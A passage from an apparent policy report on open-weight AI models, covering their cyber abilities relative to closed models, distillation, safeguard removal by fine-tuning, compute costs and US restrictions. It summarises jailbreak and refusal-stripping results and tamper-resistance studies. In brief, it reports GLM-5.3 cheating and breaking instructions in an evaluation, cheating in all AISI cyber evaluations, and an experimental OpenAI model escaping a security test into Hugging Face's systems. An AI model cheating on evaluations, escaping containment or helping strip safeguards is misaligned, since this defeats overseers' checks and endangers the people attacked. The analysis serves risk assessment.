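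Open models were well short of this in early summer. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with earlier closed models. On 70 short tasks, ranging from novice to expert level, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it, and V4 Pro did about as well as one released five months before it. On "The Last Ones", GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than a second-tier Anthropic model released seven months before it, which put its lag on that test at more than seven months. In CAISI's general evaluation, V4 Pro trailed by eight months.

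AISI gives more weight to the short tasks because it has more of them. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls halfway through a network lacks the hacking skill for the next step or loses track of a long task. Its internal tests had put open models 6 to 10 months behind through most of 2025, so it concluded that the gap had narrowed. But AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, had put the gap at 4 to 8 months using other people's data. The difference between those two estimates is a reason not to read much into a shift of 2 or 3 months.

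*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports ten attempts by K3 at "The Last Ones". K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the task in one of the ten attempts. An open-weight model therefore repeated the April completion about three months later, but less reliably than the best closed models, which finished six or seven times out of ten.

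K3 did far worse at building exploits, the programs that turn a software flaw into a break-in. Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench tests models on 41 real flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Models get partial credit for early stages, such as crashing the engine. The final stage is running code of the attacker's choice on the victim's machine. K3 reached the final stage for none of the flaws, while the leading closed models reached it for 20 on average. K3 still scored higher overall than GLM-5.2, with 32% to its 24%.

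The two institutes called the results preliminary. They tested K3 before its weights were released, and its hosting arrangements limited them to a few evaluations. They also capped each network attack at 100 million tokens, and models tend to do better with larger budgets. The Decoder reported that when Lyptus Research gave OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex ten million tokens instead of two million, the length of hacking task it could handle rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours of human work. Lyptus also estimated that open models were 5.7 months behind closed ones. The best models had been doubling the length of task they could handle every 5.7 months, so by this measure an open model handles tasks about half as long as the best closed model does.

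Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, four weeks after K3's launch. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company held back the weights for two weeks of safety work because it considered the model so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. It then published them under the MIT licence, one of the most permissive (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*). In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". They found that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits by itself.

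Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which sells a competing product and made Mythos Preview, so their judgement needs outside support, and it has some. CAISI also rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested GLM-5.3 on real software. Firefox's makers publish fixes for flaws some time before the fixes reach users. GLM-5.3 used the published fixes to build working attacks on six recent Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. The attacks would only have required a victim to open a web page.

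This is easier than finding an unknown flaw, since the fix shows where to look. There is also some doubt about how to interpret GLM-5.3's test results. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Irregular saw the model succeed at multistage attacks but caught it cheating and breaking instructions in a separate evaluation. Cheating isn't limited to Chinese or open models. AISI reported in July that it had found some cheating in all of its cyber evaluations.

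Epoch's estimate is slightly less alarming than Anthropic's. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds that GLM-5.3 matches the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) count back from October to March or April, around when the frontier reached the Mythos Preview level. Counting back from GLM-5.3's release in August would instead give January or February, before Mythos Preview existed.

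Open models appear to have partly reached the April level during the summer. K3 got through the "The Last Ones" network once, and GLM-5.3 can build the kind of exploits that K3 had failed to build. But AISI's list of publications up to late October includes no test of GLM-5.3, and K3's single success is far from enough to show that an open model can get through the network as reliably as the best closed models. No published result shows an open model coming close to what GPT-6 Astra did in December.

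The delay gave defenders about four to five months. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview to selected organisations, which used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before GLM-5.3's weights were released. Kokotajlo's side would predict this kind of benefit from a lead, though here it was on a small scale and did not involve superintelligence. If the same lag held for GPT-6 Astra, an open model of similar hacking ability would arrive around the middle of 2027. AISI cautions against such extrapolation because it cannot tell from its July results whether open models will reproduce the large jumps that closed models made in April.

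Cost will affect how much attackers use the open versions. A full-length attempt on the network cost AISI about $85 with Opus 4.6. At advertised prices, it would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker who needs only one success may prefer a weaker model that can make 70 attempts for the same money, provided it can succeed at all.

### How much of Chinese progress is borrowed

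A measured lag is little help in predicting what would happen if the leader stopped. Kokotajlo has claimed that slowing the United States would slow China too. If Chinese labs mainly copy American models, he is right, and an American pause would be much safer than one would infer from the lag alone.

There is good reason to think that they copy something. The White House has accused Moonshot of distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that Moonshot, DeepSeek and a third Chinese company, MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed more than 3.4 million of these to Moonshot. OpenAI has made similar complaints about DeepSeek. Anthropic and OpenAI are commercial rivals of the companies they accuse, but only they can see the traffic on their own services.

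A few million conversations can matter a great deal in post-training, where developers teach a model to use tools or work through long tasks. But they are a tiny amount of text compared with the trillions of words used in a large model's first round of training. Analysts at Brookings, a Washington think tank, argue that distillation explains only part of Chinese progress, and K3's engineering supports that view. Moonshot says changes to K3's architecture and training made it about 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2 at turning computation into ability. A competitor can't learn how to make such changes from a chatbot's answers, although it might learn some of them from published American research.

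Epoch estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train Kimi K2.5, against a speculative estimate of 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5. K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 on the Capabilities Index less than six months after GPT-5's release, with about an eleventh of the training compute. Moonshot could have achieved this through better methods, by training on other models' answers or, most likely, both.

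Hacking is a more revealing comparison because the American companies try to stop their public models from helping with it. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's weakness at exploits. This makes sense because a model that learns from Claude's answers will learn least where Claude refuses to answer. Heavy distillation would therefore leave the sort of gap that the British and American testers found.

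According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and attributes all the improvement to artificial practice environments and more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewarded for success. If Z.ai's account is accurate, it went from well behind K3's level to near Mythos Preview's in two months, largely by letting its model practise. Z.ai could hardly have distilled Mythos Preview, which was open only to selected organisations. But it could have learned from other American models sold to the public, and Mythos Preview had already shown that such an ability was possible.

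Chinese developers can also increasingly use Chinese models to help with AI research. Late in K3's development, an early version of the model did most of the team's work on optimising kernels, the low-level programs that make AI run fast on chips. In Moonshot's tests, the finished K3 was roughly as good at this as Fable 5 and clearly better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Chinese developers therefore no longer need an American model for kernel work, though this is only one part of AI research.

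By the lag formula, if the United States halted completely and open developers kept their normal pace (v = 0, w = 1), they would close a lag of four to seven months in four to seven months. If half of their progress came from American models and that half stopped at once (w = 0.5), they would need eight to fourteen months.

The borrowed half of China's progress, however, would probably not stop at once. Distillation works best when the model being copied is well ahead of the one learning from it. When an American halt began, the existing closed models would still be half a year ahead, and Chinese laboratories could keep learning from them as long as they stayed on sale. Progress from distillation would slow only as the laboratories caught up and had fewer better answers to copy. Kokotajlo's claim is therefore strongest for the period after China has caught up, when its laboratories would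 have to make discoveries without an American model to follow. To make the slowdown take effect earlier, the American government would have to keep its best models from foreign customers as well as stop the training of new ones.

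## Fine-tuning after release: removing safeguards and adding abilities

Models that have already been released would remain available after a halt to new training runs, and anyone with enough chips could keep training them. Further training can remove a model's refusals, so that it uses its existing abilities to help criminals, or it can make the model more capable than it was at release. Researchers have mostly studied the removal of refusals, but new abilities are the greater threat to a deal that freezes AI at some level of ability, because AI would then keep improving on computers the deal doesn't cover.

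### What a developer gives up

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and outside testers found that the new version flattered people excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the old version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI published later that year. People download it more than three million times a month. OpenAI could publish a corrected version, but it could not make anyone switch to it or delete the old one.

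A closed developer also uses safeguards outside the model, including filters on questions and answers, identity checks on customers, and staff who look for abuse and close accounts. Someone running a downloaded copy can leave out the filters, and the developer can't see what the copy is doing. The only safeguards left are the ones trained into the weights, and the user can retrain the weights.

Z.ai, the maker of GLM-5.3, concedes all of this in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which it wrote with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. The framework recommends judging an open model by the most that a well-resourced outsider could extract from it through fine-tuning, not by its behaviour on release day. An open model should therefore count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one.

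The framework leaves out loss of control on the grounds that there is no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. This omission matters for a slowdown meant to prevent loss of control. Developers train models to accept oversight in much the same way as they train them to refuse harmful requests, and the experiments on refusals give little reason to expect the oversight training to last once other people fine-tune the model.

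### Refusals come off cheaply

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) recounts that in 2023 researchers undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2 70B for less than $200 of computing. Another team did something similar with about a hundred training examples. Closed models are also vulnerable when their developers sell fine-tuning as a service, and researchers have removed the safeguards from at least one this way. But those developers can inspect customers' training data or stop selling the service.

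The broadest test since then is *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open models of up to 8 billion parameters, searching through 40 settings for each combination. An automatic grader scored the altered models from 0 to 1 on how fully and convincingly they answered harmful requests. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general knowledge, since a model that answers every request but has lost its abilities poses little threat. Every model scored above 0.74 under the attack that worked best on it. Even fine-tuning on harmless data raised the scores somewhat, so a company can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards while adapting it for its own use.

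In a smaller check on two larger models, 64 harmful examples were enough to bring a 32-billion-parameter model to a score of 0.86 and a 70-billion-parameter model to 0.93. The 70-billion-parameter model is still a fortieth of the size of Kimi K3. The score measures willingness and plausibility, so it can't establish that the instructions would work.

There is less evidence on the largest models. *Guardrails Under Test*, an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, reports the successful removal of refusals from Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters. It adds that the procedure is harder on larger models and can damage the model, and that nobody outside Moonshot knew how K3 would respond to it. In a pilot test the article describes, 27 models given requests related to terrorism fully refused 57% of the time overall. Two models whose safeguards had been deliberately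 removed complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Two models are too few to show how much ability a model usually loses when its safeguards are removed.

Some Chinese models refuse few harmful requests even before fine-tuning. According to Just Security, one DeepSeek model complied with every request that CAISI made for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them. UK AISI and CAISI found in July that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to build exploits or attack networks. Neither test involved fine-tuning, so the results don't show how well these models resist tampering, but attackers have no reason to tamper with a model that already does what they ask.

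DeepSeek V4 Pro refused every harmful request that Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) put to it directly in *Security Stress Test*. But three jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request so that the model drops its refusals, succeeded 98% to 100% of the time. The quickest took about 15 minutes and reused text that someone had posted on social media for an earlier DeepSeek model. DeepSeek can block that text on its own service, but not in the copies people have downloaded.

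Not all open models have weak safeguards, however. Falcon3, an open model from Abu Dhabi, was one of the two safest in the terrorism pilot, alongside Anthropic's Claude, and China's MiniMax came close behind. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues that developers should have to install safeguards even if a determined user can remove them. This is sensible because many users will never try to remove them, though it does little to stop the few who will.

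### Safeguards that are supposed to last

For several years researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive further training. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, sorted fifteen such defences into two groups. Some are meant to make training on harmful material ineffective. Others let the training work but are meant to destroy the model's general ability in the process, so that it complies with harmful requests but is useless to the attacker. All fifteen are designed for an attacker with limited means, but a real attacker can decide how long to train after seeing the finished weights.

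Zloczower and colleagues tested what happens if the attacker keeps going. They applied six defences to four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, then trained each combination on 9,000 harmful questions and answers at three different learning rates. In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release, by an average of 0.37 on the same 0-to-1 scale. However, one defence kept harmfulness low throughout on one of the four models, and some attacks succeeded only by damaging the model. The attack was not designed to get around any particular defence, so a clever attacker should do better. The study did not test whether the defences would work better on a much larger model.

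Filtering the training data works much better, at least for biology. The idea is that fine-tuning can't revive knowledge the model never had. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Before training some of them, they used a list of suspicious terms to flag documents about dangerous biology, and in one version a small classifier then rechecked some of the flagged documents. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training. The strictest version removed about 8% of the documents from the main training data, and the team saw no loss of ability on unrelated subjects.

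They then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed by training them on 305 million tokens of scientific text on the relevant biology. The models still resisted after 10,000 training steps. The best methods for making a finished model "unlearn" something withstand at most several hundred steps, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

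That attack took 17 hours on two chips. It used 0.06% as many tokens as the original training, so about one part in 1,800 of the computation. An attacker willing to spend 1% could train for 18 times as long, and O'Brien and colleagues did not test that. They also measured knowledge with harmless questions from neighbouring subjects, not the ability to make a weapon. The filtered models could use dangerous information if a user pasted it into the prompt, and no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and pasted information together. (As O'Brien and colleagues point out, a person who can already find the right passage may not gain much from the model.)

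Partial filtering may achieve nothing. OpenAI roughly halved several sets of biology data when it trained gpt-oss, and the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that had all the data. Filtering may never be practical for hacking, because a model needs to understand software flaws to fix them. Casper and colleagues list such closely linked skills as an open problem. Filtering also can't change K3 or GLM-5.3, whose weights are already public.

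### OpenAI's attack on its own model

The most thorough attempt to measure both effects of fine-tuning on one model is OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, August 2025). Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, the researchers tried to make it as dangerous as they could. They assumed a skilled attacker with millions of dollars to spend on chips, who could do a great deal of further training but couldn't build such a model from scratch.

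The first step was to remove the model's refusals with reinforcement learning that rewarded it for complying. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its abilities.

For biology, the researchers gave the model a web browser and trained it on specialist questions and on laboratory protocols containing deliberate errors. Its scores rose substantially, partly because it no longer refused to answer. The published model had scored zero on one test because it declined every question. After the extra training, the model was still worse than human experts at finding errors in protocols.

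To improve the model's hacking, Wallace and colleagues trained it on 264 competition puzzles that involve breaking into a system. This barely helped. On professional-level puzzles the improvement was within the margin of error, and in simulated networks no version of the model succeeded without hints. The model misjudged time limits, misused its tools and gave up too early, general weaknesses that training on hacking did not fix. They estimated that it would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three quarters of the professional set.

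The altered models scored below o3, OpenAI's leading closed model a few months earlier, on nearly every internal test, though they roughly matched it on a set of outside biology tests. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety group concluded the altered models did not reach its "High" danger level. OpenAI released the model.

The researchers worked for the company about to release the model, but they were frank about the study's limits. Their training sets were small, their tools were basic, and they did not try putting the filtered biology documents back. They also warned that a series of releases could reach a dangerous level even if each one added little. The study is good evidence about gpt-oss but much weaker evidence about the open models of late 2026, which can work through long tasks without the blunders that held gpt-oss back.

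### Making a published model better

DeepScaleR, the $4,500 mathematics model that came up in the 2025 dispute, is now an old example. Companies have since put far more computation into far larger open models.

Cursor, an American company that makes a coding tool, trained Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 into a specialised programming model, Composer 2. It continued the model's pretraining on code-heavy data, then used reinforcement learning on programming tasks. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives frontier-level scores on public software engineering tests. Cursor ran the reinforcement learning on another company's platform, according to a Moonshot statement reproduced by Willison (2026), so a developer doesn't need its own data centre for this kind of training.

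In May 2026 Cursor released Composer 2.5, which starts from the same K2.5 weights. It ranked third on Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents and first on one difficult programming test, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. K2.5 was only about as capable as GPT-5.

Cursor's own training of Composer 2.5 was expensive. *Model Drop* (2026), a newsletter article and the only source for the figure, puts it at 85% of the computation behind the model. If that is right, Cursor used almost six times as much computation as Moonshot had used for K2.5. Epoch's estimate for K2.5 would then put Cursor's share at about 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, half of what Epoch guesses OpenAI used for GPT-5. If a rented H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, that much training would cost about $46 million and take 10,000 chips about three months.

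| Model | Further training | Share of original training compute | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | under $200 | far below 1% | refusals removed |
| *Deep Ignorance* models | 305 million tokens | 0.06% | most of the missing knowledge still missing |
| gpt-oss-120b | assumed budget in the millions of dollars | not published | refusals near zero, biology better, hacking about the same |
| Composer 2.5 | about 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | about 570% | near the top in coding |
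| GLM-5.3 | not published | not published | large gain in hacking over GLM-5.2 |

Most of the low prices quoted for fine-tuning are for removing refusals. A large gain in ability can cost more than the original model did, an amount that many companies and most governments could afford but a terrorist cell could not.

### Can fine-tuning pass a frozen frontier?

Cursor's Composer 2.5 is evidence that further training can bring an open-weight model level with the best closed models in one field, and slightly ahead of them on a single test. Cursor did this within months, while the closed models were still improving. If they stopped improving, Cursor or a similar developer could have years to catch up.

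GLM-5.3 is the more worrying case because its gain was in hacking, and Z.ai credits that gain to post-training on an unchanged base model. GLM-5.2 had matched closed models from about February in AISI's short hacking tasks. If GLM-5.3 reached the level of Mythos Preview, as Anthropic's researchers believe, then two months of post-training produced the same gain that the closed frontier made between February and April. In the lag formula, this would mean that w stayed near 1 without a new base model. Epoch's lower estimate of GLM-5.3 would make w smaller. Under either estimate, a ban on new base models alone would not bring w to zero.

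Nobody knows how long such gains could continue from one base, because developers have had no reason to keep training an old model for years. The base does seem to matter. Cursor's *A technical report on Composer 2* (Rush) reports that the better the model's basic knowledge of code, the more it gained from later reinforcement learning. Cursor is now training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times the total computation, which it probably wouldn't pay for if it expected K2.5 to keep improving as fast.

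The ceiling probably also varies by subject. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer. A computer can check whether a program runs or an exploit opens a machine, but not whether a virus would grow. Dangerous biology also depends more on knowledge, much of which comes from the original training. So reinforcement learning adds least in biology, where data filtering works best, and can add a lot in hacking, where filtering is of little use. If published models pass a frozen frontier, they will most likely do it first in hacking and programming. Programming is a large part of AI research, so gains there could make further gains easier.

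Almost all work on tamper resistance is meant to preserve refusals, which would not help here. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) aims at something closer to what a freeze would need, a published model that works normally but can't learn one designated skill from innocent-looking data. But a freeze would have to block improvement at AI research as a whole, a far broader target than one skill.

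A treaty would therefore have to limit post-training as well as new models, as MIRI's draft does. This looks feasible for post-training at Composer's scale, because inspectors who keep track of chips could notice ten thousand of them working for three months. They would not notice $200 worth of fine-tuning. A freeze could plausibly limit how capable published models become, but it would not control what people do with the abilities those models already have.

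### What attackers and defenders gain

An attack requires more than a model that doesn't refuse. In Hall's *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, the Cambridge researcher Hanna Foerster says much of the danger lies in the software around a model, which lets it run code and act on its own. Someone making a biological weapon also needs materials, equipment and practical skill. *Guardrails Under Test* presents the sceptics' case that terrorists have historically chosen technology that is cheap, simple and easy to get, and that AI may make them more efficient without transforming what they can do.

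The article accepts most of this but draws the opposite conclusion, because running a model stripped of its safeguards on a private computer is cheap and simple and leaves no account for the police to find. This reply is convincing for small models, but K3 won't fit on a private computer, and Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest models to come mainly from well-resourced groups. Their own framework, however, also describes how groups with fewer resources could use such models. One competent team can remove a model's safeguards and pass it on, and if that team also rents out access, its customers need neither chips nor skill.

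Tech Against Terrorism, the organisation behind the pilot, has recorded more than 30 plots or attacks in which people got practical help from AI. More than 70 people died in them. The count covers at least 11 AI tools, including closed ones, and doesn't show how many of the attacks would have failed without those tools.

NVIDIA and two dozen other organisations, including Microsoft, Meta and the security company CrowdStrike, argue in NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) that open models also help defenders. They acknowledge that developers permanently lose control of the weights they release, but say that when attackers use advanced AI, defenders need models of comparable ability. Many of the signatories have a commercial interest in open models because they sell chips or build products on them.

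However, they have a good example from summer 2026, when an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a security test and into the systems of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. Hall reports that when Hugging Face investigated, commercial American models refused to analyse some of the malicious code because of safeguards meant to stop attackers, so the company used a Chinese open-weight model instead.

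The argument is strongest where a defender can act as fast as an attacker. A company can use an open model to find a flaw in its own software and fix it the same day. The argument is weaker where a fix has to reach millions of people, as with the Firefox fixes that GLM-5.3 turned into attacks. It is weaker still in biology, because a model can help design a vaccine in an afternoon but can't manufacture it or test it on people.

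In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights. That was reasonable when the best open models could do little that a search engine couldn't. By late 2026 open models can build working exploits, and defenders' best protection has been getting more capable models a few months before attackers do. A long freeze would eliminate that lead. Attackers and defenders would then have models of about the same ability, and the outcome would depend on how many flaws the defenders had fixed by then.

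## Chinese weights in other countries, and what American restrictions can reach

Nobody knows how many copies of Chinese open-weight models are running, or where. A joint report by two Republican committee chairs in the US House of Representatives gives a partial answer for American companies. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) posted it on 20 November, after seven months of document requests and briefings. There is less evidence for other countries, but what the models need to run is easier to work out.

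### Downloads and actual use

Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads from the leading site for open models in the year before the House report, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Many people who download a model alter it and publish the result. Luong's *Two Loops* (2026) reports that by March 2026 Hugging Face held more than 100,000 such derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models, the largest family on the site. Luong wrote the paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress.

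Neither figure measures use. An automated system that fetches the same file every time it restarts adds to the downloads without adding a user, and an engineer may try a model for an afternoon and delete it. But a company may download a model once and use it to serve millions of customers. A model small enough to run on a phone also counts the same as Kimi K3.

Engineers at DoorDash, the food delivery company, had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers. The company had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families on which it spent at least $5,000 each in computing and operating costs, a small sum for a company of its size, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash thought it would need up to six months to replace one model embedded in a larger system, but that it could drop most of the others almost immediately.

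Airbnb depends on Chinese models more visibly, running customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer, so sales figures would not include either company.

Anysphere built Composer 2, its Cursor coding model, on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. This was even harder to spot, and the public learned of it only after an independent developer identified the underlying model. The House chairs describe the three companies as illustrations, and three cases are too few to estimate what share of American AI use relies on Chinese models. But they show that large, well-advised businesses use these models in ordinary work, and that an outsider may not be able to tell.

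### National projects and commercial hosts

Some governments have built on Chinese weights too. In September 2025 a state university in Abu Dhabi and the Emirati company G42 released K2 Think, a reasoning model made from a Qwen model (and unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2). Two months later AI Singapore, a national research programme, released a Qwen-based version of SEA-LION, its family of models for South-East Asian languages. Earlier versions used models from Meta and Google.

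Both projects started from models with 32 billion parameters, about 1% of the size of K3. At half a byte per parameter, such a model takes up 16 gigabytes and fits on a good laptop. These models are useful national tools, but they are far from the frontier. Both governments already have their copies, so Singapore, for example, could keep using its model if China stopped publishing new ones.

Most customers for the largest open models pay a host to run them instead of downloading them. The host runs the model on its own machines and charges by the token. Several of the biggest hosts are American. Microsoft offers DeepSeek R1 through its cloud service, and Amazon began offering Z.ai's GLM-5.3 in October 2026, according to *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (Tao, 2026). Tao writes for the Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, which heard about the Amazon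 listing from Z.ai.

American law can reach hosts like these. A host knows who its customers are, can filter their requests, and can withdraw the model, so hosting restores part of the control that the developer gave up by publishing the weights. This control matters less the more easily customers can do without a host.

### What it takes to run a large model

Developers often store each parameter in 4 bits, or half a byte, so a model with one trillion parameters, roughly the size of Kimi K2, takes up about 500 gigabytes. A standard AI server has eight chips. If each chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, as Nvidia's H100 does, the server has 640 gigabytes, enough to hold the model and leave about 140 for the text it is processing.

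That is enough to run the model, but a single server can generate only a limited amount of text. If it produces 2,000 tokens a second across all users, it can run 40 AI agents that each write continuously at 50 tokens a second. A thousand such agents would need 25 servers, or 200 chips.

People chatting with a model use much less. If each person receives 10,000 tokens a day (around 7,500 words), a million people need an average of about 116,000 tokens a second. Usage peaks at certain times of day, so a host might want three times that capacity, or about 1,400 chips.

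K3's 2.8 trillion parameters only just fit in the memory of 18 H100s, so in practice an operator would use three full servers, or 24 chips. K3 also uses 104 billion parameters for each token, against 32 billion for Kimi K2, so each token takes about 3.25 times as much computation. The table's figures depend on the assumptions that a chip's output falls by the same factor and that an H100 rents for $2 an hour.

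| Task | One trillion parameters | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Run one copy of the model | 8 chips, $140,000 a year | 24 chips, $420,000 a year |
| Run 1,000 agents | 200 chips, $3.5 million | 650 chips, $11 million |
| Run 10,000 agents | 2,000 chips, $35 million | 6,500 chips, $114 million |
| Chat with a million people a day | 1,400 chips, $24 million | 4,500 chips, $79 million |

The speed of 2,000 tokens a second is an assumption, and a well-tuned service could be several times faster. Newer chips also have more memory. Eight Nvidia B300s hold about 2,300 gigabytes, so K3 fits in a single server. As a rough check, K3's output would cost about $7 per million tokens to generate on fully occupied H100s, and most hosts charged $15 when the weights came out. No host keeps its machines busy all the time, so the estimate seems roughly right.

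A criminal gang could therefore afford K3. Renting 24 chips for a weekend would cost about $2,300, and the gang may need only a few dozen agents. It might first have to remove the model's refusals, but the House report cites an estimate of just $4,400 for cutting GLM-5.3's refusal rate from about 95% to between 3% and 6%. An attack like this may already have happened. In late September and early October 2026, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks. According to press accounts cited by the House Homeland Security Committee, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model.

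A hospital group, a university or a medium-sized company could run a trillion-parameter model for its own staff on one or two servers. Airbnb's assistant gives a sense of scale. If each of its 80,000 daily exchanges needed 1,000 tokens of output, one eight-chip server could produce all of them in less than half a day. (Reading the customers' messages would take extra time.)

A government could afford even ten thousand agents, since the $114 million a year for K3 is small beside most countries' defence budgets. An intelligence service could keep the whole operation on its own premises. Chinese military buyers want something similar. IANS reports that, for one project, they wanted four Chinese companies' models installed on an isolated network. No hosting company can monitor such a network, and a foreign inspector would have to find it before inspecting it.

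But a few thousand chips would not let a third country join a race for superintelligence. In AI 2027, OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4. Running that many K3 agents, even at the modest speed assumed here, would take about 195,000 H100s. Further training on the scale of Cursor's Composer 2.5 would need around 10,000 chips for three months. Gulf states with very large data centres might manage this, as might a few rich countries in Europe and Asia. Most countries could use or misuse the published models but do little to improve them.

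The smallest installations are the hardest to control, because eight or 24 chips fit in a back room. A deal to stop people from running published models would need rules for clusters of that size.

### The restrictions Washington weighed in July

On 20 July 2026, four days after Moonshot launched K3, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that the launch had revived efforts inside the administration to keep American companies from using Chinese models. According to The Decoder, the Commerce Department had drafted rules against Chinese open-source models as early as summer 2025, but advisers who favoured lighter regulation had blocked them. By July, some of those advisers had lost influence after personnel changes at the White House.

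ChinaTechNews.com's *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) reports that officials wanted to discourage companies from using Chinese models without formally banning them, through regulatory pressure, limits on government purchasing and security warnings. One option was an executive order that would make American hosts meet security requirements and accept legal liability for the Chinese models they run.

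Such an order would bind Amazon, Microsoft and smaller American hosts. It would most affect very large models like K3, because few users have the machines to run them. It would not bind a host in Singapore or Frankfurt, or anyone with their own server. Some customers would stop using Chinese models. Others would move to a foreign host, especially those with something to hide. Uko (2026) writes in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* that downloadable weights could make an outright ban nearly impossible to enforce.

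That is true of individuals and criminals but less true of big companies. Airbnb and DoorDash have lawyers, auditors and shareholders, and they handed over documents when Congress asked. They would almost certainly obey a ban, so a restriction on Chinese models would work best on the users least likely to attack anyone.

#### The Entity List and sanctions

The Commerce Department had also considered putting several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, a register of foreign organisations to which Americans may not export certain goods and technology without a licence. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) describes this as effectively a ban on using the laboratories' models without permission, but Z.ai's history suggests otherwise. The company has been on the list since January 2025 and has since published GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3,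 and Amazon now offers GLM-5.3 to its customers.

The Entity List restricts what Americans send to a listed company. A listing can cut Z.ai off from American chips and technical help, which may slow its next model. It doesn't stop people from downloading a file that Z.ai has already published, because they send the company nothing.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested that the government could impose sanctions on Chinese laboratories that publish frontier models. Sanctions usually forbid Americans to do business with the target. They would affect K3 because its licence requires large hosts to sign an agreement with Moonshot, which American hosts could no longer do. They would have less effect on GLM-5.3, whose licence requires no agreement or payment from hosts.

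Officials also discussed using the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, according to Just Security. This 1977 law lets a president restrict commercial transactions after declaring a national emergency. But it exempts "information or informational materials", and in 2020 a federal judge relied partly on that exemption to block restrictions on TikTok. A company that wanted to keep using Chinese weights could argue that a published file of numbers is information, but no court has settled whether the exemption covers model weights.

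#### The old exemption for published weights

Another idea, which Just Security calls "puzzling", was to apply export controls to what American companies buy or use from abroad. Export controls govern what leaves a country, and they have long made exceptions for published material. The American regulations generally don't cover technology and software that are freely available to the public.

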